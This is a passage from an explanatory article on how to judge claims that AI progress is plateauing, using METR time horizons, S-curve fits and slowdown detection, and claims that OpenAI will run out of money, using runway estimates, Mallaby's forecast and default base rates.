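| 2 | Time horizon | The best time horizon stops growing | Too few long tasks; guessed human times; untested models | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Claims about well-specified software work |
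| 3 | Success on real work | Flat success on a fixed set of tasks | Staff delegate different tasks; the definition of success changes | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% | Claims about usefulness at one company, if the tasks stay fixed |
| 4 | Single benchmark | Several new models with the same mid-range score | Saturation; training for the test | MMLU saturated; Humanity's Last Exam at 44.7% in April 2026 | Claims about that skill only |
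| 5 | Economic use | Customers stop using more | Slow adoption; prices; recessions | Revenue growing eightfold a year in early 2026 | Very little about the models |
| 6 | Users' impressions | People can't tell new models from old ones in blind comparisons | Personality; habit; hype | Mostly negative for GPT-6.2 Astra | Almost nothing by themselves |

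## Telling a slowdown from noise

If the next two frontier models disappoint, AI progress may have slowed, or both models may have scored a little low by chance, as some do even when the pace hasn't changed. Time horizon estimates are especially noisy. In a note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) says the uncertainty for a single model is often a factor of two in both directions. A few months of data are enough to suspect that the pace has halved, but it takes most of a year to be reasonably sure.

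### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Nothing grows exponentially forever, as people who expect a stall often point out. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then bends and levels off. But the early part of the curve gives almost no information about when the bend will come.

One way to write the standard S-curve, called a logistic curve, is

h = E / (1 + E/K),

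where E is a pure exponential and K is the ceiling. While E is small compared with K, the denominator is close to 1 and h is almost equal to E. The table follows a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes and at first doubles every four months. All figures are in hours.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 32 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 320 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
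| 8 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 24 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| 28 | 32 | 16 | 29 |
| 32 | 64 | 21 | 53 |
| 40 | 256 | 28 | 142 |

At month 16, the three curves are within 11% of one another, so a measurement with an error of a factor of two can't tell them apart, even though one will level off at 32 hours, one will level off at 320 hours, and one will never level off.

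The lower S-curve stops getting steeper at month 28, when it reaches half its ceiling, as every logistic curve does. It is then at half the exponential's value, a gap still only at the edge of the usual uncertainty for one model. But the time horizon is now doubling at a rate of once every eight months instead of every four. Results from several successive models would show this slowdown on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth is a straight line.

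METR similarly says in the notes to its chart that fitting a logistic curve using only its left side can produce very different ceilings from small differences in the data. It also calls the logistic a poor fit because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a little too strong, since a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling fits exponential data as well as an exponential does.

### The paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani

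In February 2026, Ge and colleagues challenged METR's view that any bend in the trend was far in the future. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon. On its original task suite, METR measured GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289. A curve that misses both by 10% is off by about half a minute for GPT-4 and 29 minutes for Opus 4.5. With squared error, the miss on Opus 4.5 counts about 2,900 times as much, while in logarithms the two misses count equally.

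A fit to raw times therefore mostly describes the newest few models, which METR also measures least precisely. The interval for Opus 4.5 on that suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. One unusually high or low result at the end of the series can move the inflection point a long way.

Fitting a line to logarithms also has a drawback. It gives a model from 2019 as much weight as the latest one, so a bend that affects only the last two or three models hardly shifts the line. Someone looking for a recent bend should fit the line and then check whether the latest models fall below it one after another.

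The paper's second model multiplies an AI system's base ability by a factor for reasoning, and lets each follow its own curve. Ge and colleagues tried an exponential, an S-curve and a flexible curve that can take almost any form, and the S-curve fitted best by far. In that fit, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning would have its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper came out. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

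They also proved that if you multiply together S-curves that bend one after another, the product looks roughly exponential until the last one bends, and then it levels off. Suppose base ability and reasoning each double every year, so that overall ability, their product, quadruples. When base ability flattens, overall ability still doubles every year, which is slower but still exponential. You can't tell from the record up to that point how soon reasoning will flatten too.

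By the same arithmetic, growth slows at each bend, so a stall should usually come after a visible slowdown, unless a new source of progress starts up in between. In METR's chart, the time horizon instead began to double faster after November 2024. For the second model to be right, reasoning must have improved much faster than base ability ever did. That is possible, but progress could then stop with little warning once reasoning flattened.

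Ge and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both are fitted in the same way, the best S-curve will always fit at least as well, even when the true trend is exponential. They also fitted the different models by different rules, so the errors aren't strictly comparable. Their assumption that abilities multiply is untested.

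The paper's stated goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. It succeeded, because METR's data at the time couldn't rule out a bend in the trend. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML keeps this caveat in its abstract but has a much firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Anyone who cites the paper as a forecast of a stall is relying on that title and ignoring the caveat.

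### Testing the curve on later models

The simple S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at that point, so the S-curve predicts that the time horizon will at most double after that date, which anyone can check.

On METR's original suite, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had 109. If the curve passed between them in June, its ceiling was about 200 to 215 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours. (The fitted curve may have run somewhat above or below these models, so the ceiling is approximate.)

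METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Even the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond the range its tasks could measure reliably.

This comparison is slightly biased against the curve, because METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and revised many of the old ones. Among the models measured on both suites, METR's estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for o3 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Some of the apparent growth since June 2025 could therefore come from the new tasks.

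A generous correction for this is to divide the result for Opus 4.6 by 1.55, the largest of those increases. That leaves 7.7 hours, still more than twice the ceiling. METR also found that the result for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, and applying both corrections leaves 4.6 hours. The result falls below the ceiling only if we also subtract around 30% for errors in METR's task lengths. That figure is METR's own very rough estimate, and these corrections probably overlap. Mythos Preview would still be above the ceiling, at about 7 hours, after the corrections for the suite and the task lengths.

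The claim that METR's time horizon passed its inflection point in June 2025 is almost certainly wrong. The time horizon may still follow an S-curve, with the inflection point yet to come. METR's tasks are also mostly software, so progress may have already slowed in fields they don't cover.

The data so far don't rule out the second model either. It predicted only about one more doubling after June 2026. METR's best figure that spring was 16 hours or more, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours. That is slightly more than one doubling, but the tasks had been revised, so it is only weak evidence against the model. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be near 160 hours by the middle of 2027, and the second model will have failed as clearly as the first.

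*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, uses the Ge paper as its main example of people declaring a slowdown too early. In its two other examples, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. Both trends continued. These examples show that the mistake is common, but they can't show how common, because the essay picked forecasts that had failed. The essay also includes a real S-curve, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limit before a better one replaced it, and has stayed at around 3,500 km/h since the last generation.

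### How quickly a change of pace shows up

Ho and colleagues used artificial data, for which they knew the true capabilities, to test how soon their capability scale would reveal a sudden change in the rate of progress. In a typical run, they created around 60 models a year and 30 benchmarks, gave each model scores on about a quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. From a chosen date, capabilities improved twice as fast. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the estimates, joined at whatever date gave the best fit. They counted a detection if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

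With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the realistic level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

But the method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data with no change of pace, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. This happens because the program tries every possible date for the break, and a noisy series usually has some date after which the points happen to rise faster. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look. How much an alarm should change a forecast also depends on how likely a change of pace was beforehand.

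Ho and colleagues then ran the method on real models. It found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose by 0.689 units a year instead of 0.352. This 1.95-fold acceleration didn't count because they required a factor of two. But it was probably real, and a threshold strict enough to prevent false detections can also miss real changes. METR's doubling time had fallen from about seven months to four at around the same time, an acceleration of 1.75 times, and a longer series on Ho and colleagues' scale gave 1.7.

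All of these experiments looked for accelerations. The lesson about false alarms carries over to slowdowns, because a program that searches every date will find spurious slowdowns just as easily. The speed of detection carries over less well. At 0.55 units a year, a doubling adds 0.55 to the pace, while a halving removes only 0.275. By the usual formula for errors in a slope, a change half as large takes about 1.6 times as long to detect, so two to three months becomes three to five. (This is a rough guide, since the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference in the simulations.)

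Slowdowns also produce less evidence, because analysts usually plot only record-breaking models, and records become rarer when progress slows. In a complete stall there would be no new records, and a line drawn through the old ones would keep its slope. To reveal a stall, a chart should show either the best score achieved by each date, which stays flat until a new model beats it, or every main model from the leading developers.

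Epoch AI used a better method in April 2026, when it compared eight possible curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released before a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added the next release and repeated this. It had chosen six months as its main test in advance. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described progress on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

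This approach avoids the main weakness of the Ge paper because it gives a curve with extra parts no credit for matching the data it was fitted to. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve did best. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the comparison didn't test whether progress was about to level off. A forecaster who expects a stall could add an S-curve and run the comparison again.

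### If the ECI trend halved

Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly drops to 7.5. A new record arrives every two months and typically lands about 1.5 points above or below the trend. The 1.5-point scatter is an assumption, but a reasonable one for illustration.

A line fitted to these records has a slope with a standard error of

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where s is the scatter, t is each release date in years and t̄ is their average. Four records over six months lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from the middle of the period. In years, the squares of these distances add up to 0.139, whose square root is 0.373, so the standard error is 1.5 / 0.373, or 4.0 points a year. Seven records over twelve months bring it down to 1.7.

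The third column below shows the range in which the measured pace would fall 95% of the time if the true pace had halved. The last column shows the chance of detecting that slowdown using a test with a 5% false positive rate.

| Data since the change | Standard error, points a year | Likely measured pace, points a year | Chance of spotting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 records over 6 months | 4.0 | −0.4 to 15.4 | 59% |
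| 5 records over 8 months | 2.8 | 1.9 to 13.1 | 84% |
| 6 records over 10 months | 2.2 | 3.3 to 11.7 | 97% |
| 7 records over 12 months | 1.7 | 4.2 to 10.8 | over 99% |

After six months, a measured pace of 7.5 is 1.9 standard errors below the old pace. This suggests a slowdown, but an unchanged trend would produce a result at least this low about 3% of the time. After a year, the same measured pace is 4.4 standard errors below the old one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

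Waiting helps more than collecting extra records from the same period. If developers released eight record-breaking models in those six months instead of four, the standard error would fall only from 4.0 to 3.2. A longer period adds records and also spreads them out, so the same scatter tilts the line less.

These figures are optimistic in treating the old pace as known exactly. If the old pace is also estimated from seven records over a year, the year-long comparison gives a difference of 3.1 standard errors instead of 4.4. If the old pace is known exactly but the scatter is 3 points instead of 1.5, the errors double and a full year gives only 2.2.

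A complete stall would be much easier to detect than a halving. The pace would drop by 15 points a year, or 3.7 standard errors after six months, as long as developers kept releasing models that could have set a record. So a commentator who says that AI progress stopped six months ago should be able to show it, but showing that it slowed by half may take longer.

### Choosing where the trend starts

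All of this assumes that the forecaster picked the starting date before looking at the results. People often look at a chart first and start measuring where it seems to bend. Ho and colleagues' program did this, which is a large part of why its false-alarm rate was so high.

Even without noise, the trend's start date can determine whether progress seems to have slowed. In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If it then doubled every 130 days for a year, progress would be about 50% faster than the trend since 2019, about the same as the trend since 2023, and about a third slower than the trend since 2024.

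A one-time jump can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a new method adds 5 points to the ECI while the underlying pace stays at 15 points a year. The index rises 20 points in the year of the jump and 15 in the next, which looks like a 25% slowdown. Claude Mythos may have been such a jump, which thezvi considers a defensible reading of the public models. If so, a forecaster who starts measuring just before it will later see growth slow even if the underlying pace holds.

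Starting dates also affect rules of thumb about how long a trend will last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who have no better model use Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it survives another s years is t / (t + s). Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But if the current trend began with the break of April 2024, it was two years old, and the chance was 50%. Both figures cover any change in the trend, including an acceleration, so neither is the chance of a stall.

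To avoid mistaking noise for a slowdown, a forecaster can write down the starting date, the measure and the test in advance, then use only data that arrive afterwards. If that is impossible, the forecaster can at least try several reasonable starting dates and report all the results. A slowdown that appears with only one starting date is probably noise.

### Judging by one release

The first headlines about a stall often follow a disappointing launch. In the ECI example, a record set two months after the last one should be 2.5 points higher at the old pace and 1.25 points higher at the new one. The difference is smaller than the normal scatter of a single score, so one release is very weak evidence of whether the pace has changed.

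Time horizon estimates are even noisier. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, more than double the 320 minutes it had estimated for Opus 4.5, which was less than three months older. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was only about a third higher. Most of the difference came from four optimisation problems on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded almost every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

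Better performance can even lower a model's measured time horizon. METR recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which would be strictly better than its actual performance. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve shallow, so it fell to 50% only at a long task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter length. The time horizon at 80% success, however, nearly doubled, to over two hours.

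A main author on METR's original work warned in January that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). Still, a single release can sometimes be enough. Opus 4.6 was strong evidence against the June 2025 inflection point because a curve with that inflection point left little room for further growth. It would have been weak evidence on whether the doubling time was four months or five.

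### Treating records as independent

The worked example also assumes that each record's error is independent. In practice the errors are linked, because each record must beat the one before. If a model scores 3 points above the trend by chance, later models that score on trend can't set a record until the trend catches up. That takes about two and a half months if the trend rises 15 points a year, and nearly five months if it rises 7.5. The chart is flat for that time even though progress hasn't slowed.

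The problem becomes serious when an analyst fills the gaps by carrying the best score forward, so that every day of the year has a value, and then gives all 365 values to a statistics program. The program will treat them as separate measurements and report a standard error of about 0.3 points a year, when the seven actual records support 1.7. Almost any fluctuation will then look significant. Epoch AI also used daily values, partly because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress, but it tested its results by removing whole blocks of days at a time instead of single days.

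Models also share errors because they take the same tests. An error that raises every score equally leaves the slope unchanged, but one that grows as models improve distorts it. By METR's own analysis of how long its tasks take people, about 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Most of the longest figures are probably too high, which would inflate the strongest models' time horizons most and make growth look faster than it is. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' results more than those of earlier models.

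The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another source of shared error. If models improve steadily, their time horizons will rise quickly through that range and then appear to slow. This may explain some of the fast growth in 2024, but it can't explain growth from one hour to twelve.

Errors like these can hide a modest slowdown, but only large ones could hide a stall. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the latest figure is 30% too high relative to the first one, true growth was about sixfold and the doubling time was about four and a half months.

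## Testing claims that an AI developer will fail

Forecasts that a company such as OpenAI will fail need the same checks as forecasts of a stall, with accounts in place of benchmarks. "Fail" is as vague a word as "plateau", and can mean any of these:

- insolvency, when the company can't pay what it owes
- a rescue or forced sale, when it runs short of money and a richer company or a government steps in
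- a down round, when it sells new shares at a lower valuation than before
- the loss of its technical lead
- missing its own plan for revenue, costs or fundraising

A company can miss its plan and still be far from insolvency. Suppose a developer has $80 billion in cash and plans for $50 billion of revenue and $80 billion of spending next year. If revenue is only $40 billion, the company misses its target by 20% and uses $40 billion of cash instead of $30 billion, but at that rate its cash would still last two years.

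OpenAI was in a similar position in late 2026. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. OpenAI fell short of its plan, but this wasn't a down round, because the new valuation of $1.25 trillion was still 47% above the one in March.

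A developer can lose its technical lead and still survive. Noahpinion's *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails* lists Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia among early leaders that lost to competitors, and Nokia is still in business. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans doubts that OpenAI has a clear lead, since it has no unique technology or product. Even if he is right, OpenAI could still repay its creditors in full.

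### Revenue, losses and cash

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period. A run rate is recent revenue, often from a single month, scaled up to a full year.

OpenAI booked about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $40 billion a year, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In October, its annual run rate was about $50 billion, based on $4.2 billion in one month. It expected to book about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. All three figures can be right because sales grew during the year.

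Run rates are also easy to misreport. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, points out that the October figure was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who said the run rate was $50 billion and that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year. Someone may have passed on the projection as the current figure, but outsiders can't tell.

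A company has an operating loss when its running costs exceed its revenue. Companies often publish an "adjusted" figure that leaves out some costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost to the owners.

To estimate when a company will run out of money, a forecaster needs to know its cash burn, which is the money that leaves the company minus the money that comes in. Cash burn can be higher than the operating loss, because a company pays for a data centre at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. It can also be lower, for instance when customers pay in advance.

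Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how far apart these measures can be.

| Measure | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Booked revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Net result | $80.7 billion loss |
| Operating result | $0.7 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating result | $1.6 billion profit |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion inflow |

The adjusted result comes from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the cash flow from Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the rest from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. About 90% of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss over six months arose because it had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As its shares became more valuable, so did its debt to the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money left the company. Most of the loss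 therefore reflected Anthropic's rising value, and anyone who took it as a sign that the company was nearly broke was mistaken.

### Calculating a runway

A company's runway is its cash divided by its cash burn per month or quarter. OpenAI publishes neither figure regularly, so an outsider has to estimate both.

In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the title is in Singapore dollars) reports that $35 billion of the money, from Amazon, depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. If OpenAI's cash burn matched its adjusted operating loss, and that loss stayed at $10.9 billion a quarter, the other $87 billion would last from April 2026 until the spring of 2028. This fits the company's own forecast. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by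 2030, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI is on track to use up the March money by 2028.

The estimate leaves out any cash OpenAI already had and any spending on equipment, and it assumes that investors pay the promised money on time. It also has three broader weaknesses.

How long a company's cash lasts depends on how its burn changes. If OpenAI's burn grew by 10% a quarter from the end of 2026, the $87 billion would run out in late November 2027, and at 20% a quarter it would run out in mid-September. Longer forecasts are even more sensitive to changes in assumptions, because burn is the difference between spending and revenue, which are both much larger. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the projected figures for 2026 to 2030: $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of spending on computing and $262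 billion of other costs. If revenue fell 20% short and spending didn't change, the burn would be $446 billion instead of $278 billion. If revenue matched the projection and OpenAI cut spending on computing by 20%, the burn would be $107 billion.

Companies can also renegotiate their commitments. OpenAI has said that it is committed to more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, then gave a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation. The $1.4 trillion may cover a longer period, but plans that change by hundreds of billions of dollars in five months are hardly fixed. A supplier whose customer can't pay will often prefer new terms to making a claim in bankruptcy court.

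Finally, investors may supply more cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. This initial public offering (IPO) and a private sale together raised about $105 billion before fees. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic has signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion in the coming years, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. Anthropic could pay that $70 billion about three times over from its June cash and the money it raised in November. The other $830 billion will have to come mostly from sales or new investors.

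### Mallaby's bet

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the best-known forecast of this kind in the New York Times on 13 January 2026. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, he wrote, "My bet is that over the next 18 months, OpenAI runs out of money." That period ends on 13 July 2027, which the press reported as "mid-2027". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* described him as an analyst who had examined the company's finances, although his column relies on press reports of OpenAI's projections.

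Mallaby wasn't forecasting a stall. He thinks that AI's promise is real and that the models have improved remarkably fast. His argument is about timing:

1. Most people who use AI pay nothing, and can switch to another free model if a developer starts charging. Profits will come later, when a model knows its user so well that leaving it is painful.
2. Until then, costs grow very quickly. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay them out of their other businesses, but OpenAI can't.
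3. OpenAI's own projections put its cash burn above $8 billion for 2025 and above $40 billion for 2028, and it had committed itself to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure.
4. It had already raised $40 billion in one round, more than any company had ever raised privately or in an IPO. The capital markets seemed unlikely to provide the far larger sums it still needed.

He concluded that Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb OpenAI. In the terms used above, he forecast a forced sale.

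The cash burn figures he cites don't support the 18-month deadline. If burn grew at a steady rate from $8 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2028, OpenAI would use about $25 billion between January 2026 and July 2027. The $40 billion it raised in 2025 could have covered that even after its 2025 losses. So the deadline depends on the infrastructure commitments coming due quickly and on investors refusing to pay for them.

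Other estimates support Mallaby's view that OpenAI would need much more money. Analysts at HSBC estimated in November 2025 that it faced a funding gap of $207 billion by 2030. That is money OpenAI would still have to find, not a loss, and the estimate gives no date before 2030. OpenAI's own forecasts have since grown. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* reports a projected cash burn of $85 billion in 2028, about double the figure Mallaby used.

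In a later interview, he saw "a real chance" of OpenAI running out of money "within the next 18 months", according to Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*. That is less confident than a bet, and the deadline is later. It is fairer to judge the column by its own date, because a forecast whose 18 months restart with each interview can never fail.

### OpenAI's finances up to December 2026

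OpenAI has confirmed some of what happened next, while other figures come from leaked documents or people whom reporters didn't name.

| Date in 2026 | Development | Status | Carried by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March | $122 billion committed at a valuation of $852 billion | OpenAI confirmed it | The Straits Times |
| 31 March | Revenue of $2 billion a month | OpenAI's own figure | The Straits Times |
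| September | No IPO in 2026 | Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed it | CNA |
| September | Plan for $856 billion of computing and $278 billion of burn by 2030 | Company presentation seen by the Financial Times | CNA |
| 6 November | First $11 billion of a new round, at $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources | Nairametrics |
| 10 November | Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal | Jin |
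| Early December | Difficulty closing the round of up to $20 billion | Six unnamed sources | Sky News Arabia |

Mallaby's premise about funding looked wrong at first. Eleven weeks after his column, OpenAI announced a round three times as large as the record he had thought so hard to beat. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, and Amazon and Nvidia sell computing or chips to OpenAI. The autumn round seems to have relied more on investment firms, and it has gone much less well. So Mallaby was wrong that OpenAI couldn't raise enough in 2026, but he may have been right about how much the capital markets would provide without help from OpenAI's suppliers.

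He was also right that most users don't pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users. But he underestimated sales to businesses, which he hardly considered as a source of income in his column. According to 金融界, OpenAI's president said in November that these sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue.

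In December 2026, Mallaby's deadline was still seven months away, so his forecast could not yet be judged, but it looked unlikely to come true. On the rough runway estimate above, OpenAI would run out of money by 13 July 2027 only if its cash burn grew by about 35% every quarter and it raised nothing more. Its adjusted operating loss grew by 8% between the second and third quarters, and it had already received some of the new funding round.

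### Multiplying the chances

For OpenAI to become insolvent by July 2027, it would have to need new money by then, fail to raise any, and find no buyer or rescuer. We can multiply the chances of these three steps, as long as each is the chance given that the earlier ones have happened. With illustrative figures of 90%, 5% and 40%,

0.90 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

The chance that OpenAI runs out of money is higher, at 4.5%, because it includes cases that end in a rescue. The table changes the illustrative figures to fit different views.

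| View | Needs new money | Can't raise any | No rescuer | Runs out of money | Insolvent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 90% | 5% | 40% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| The March money lasts | 20% | 20% | 40% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Investors refuse, but a buyer is likely | 90% | 60% | 10% | 54% | 5.4% |
| Investors refuse, and buyers are scarce too | 90% | 60% | 40% | 54% | 22% |

Critics such as Mallaby mainly dispute the 5% chance that OpenAI fails to raise money when it needs it. If OpenAI has a 90% chance of needing money, someone who thinks it will probably run out has to put the chance of failing to raise any at 56% or more. But Mallaby also expects a rich company to step in, so even he might put the chance of insolvency at only about 5%.

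An optimist would instead dispute the 90% chance that OpenAI will need more money by July 2027, because the March funding should last into 2028. Lowering that figure to 20% barely changes the chance of insolvency, because the chance of failing to raise the money if it is needed should then be higher. The table raises it from 5% to 20%. If OpenAI did run short that early, something would have gone badly wrong, such as a collapse in sales, and investors would be warier than usual.

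The chance of a rescue is the hardest to estimate. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, then backed away from the suggestion. Suppliers have stronger reasons to help. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes Nvidia as backing large debt vehicles that pay for OpenAI's data centres, while OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return.

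The companies most likely to rescue a struggling AI developer might also be short of money when it needs them. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains from outside their normal business in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes them to paper profits on investments that are hard to sell. Some of those profits could be reversed if OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation. OpenAI's backers therefore have a reason to prevent that, but they would look poorer if they failed.

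### How often such companies fail

No group of past companies closely resembles OpenAI, so base rates can only suggest a range. In the long-run default records of the credit-rating agency S&P, roughly 3% of companies rated B, which are risky but can currently pay their debts, default within a year. Roughly a quarter of companies in the CCC range, which need favourable conditions to keep paying, default in the same period. Over 18 months, the rates are about 4.5% and 35%.

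OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. Its money should last into 2028, so it looks more like the B-rated group, but a few bad quarters could change that. Default rates also count missed payments and forced debt swaps, which many companies survive.

A crash in a company's share price is far more common. The investment firm Truist found that, among 32 of the largest IPOs ever, more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026, so someone who would count such a fall as failure should start from a base rate above 50% for its first year.

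Amazon recovered after a forecast much like Mallaby's. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that it could run out of cash within four quarters unless it raised more. Amazon had sold a lot of bonds that February, just before the market turned against internet companies. It then cut costs and made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. Suria was right that Amazon was losing a lot of money, but he underestimated how far it could cut its losses before the cash ran out.

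WeWork, to which Marcus compared OpenAI, did fail. It signed long leases on buildings and rented out the space for short periods, so it owed the same rent even when its income fell. An AI developer with long computing contracts has a similar problem. WeWork abandoned its IPO in September 2019 and was close to running out of cash when its largest investor, SoftBank, rescued it a month later. It went bankrupt in November 2023. A forecaster who predicted in September 2019 that WeWork would be insolvent within 18 months would have been wrong, although its business was as weak as the forecaster thought.

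### What bonds and filings would reveal

Bond prices reflect how likely investors with money at stake think a default is. Suppose a company's one-year bond yields 6 percentage points more than a government bond, and investors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default. They would lose 60%, so the extra yield compensates them for a default risk of about 6/60, or 10%. The true risk is usually lower, because investors also want to be paid for uncertainty and for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

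In December 2026, OpenAI was still only considering borrowing on the debt markets, according to Sky News Arabia. Until it has widely traded bonds, outsiders can watch the bonds of suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, though these may fall for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

Audited accounts would help more because they show the company's cash balance, when its debts fall due and how much spending it has already promised. The runway estimate relied on guesses for these figures. American rules also require managers to disclose any substantial doubt about whether the company can meet its obligations for a year after it issues its accounts. Such a warning about OpenAI would be much stronger evidence than any columnist's prediction.

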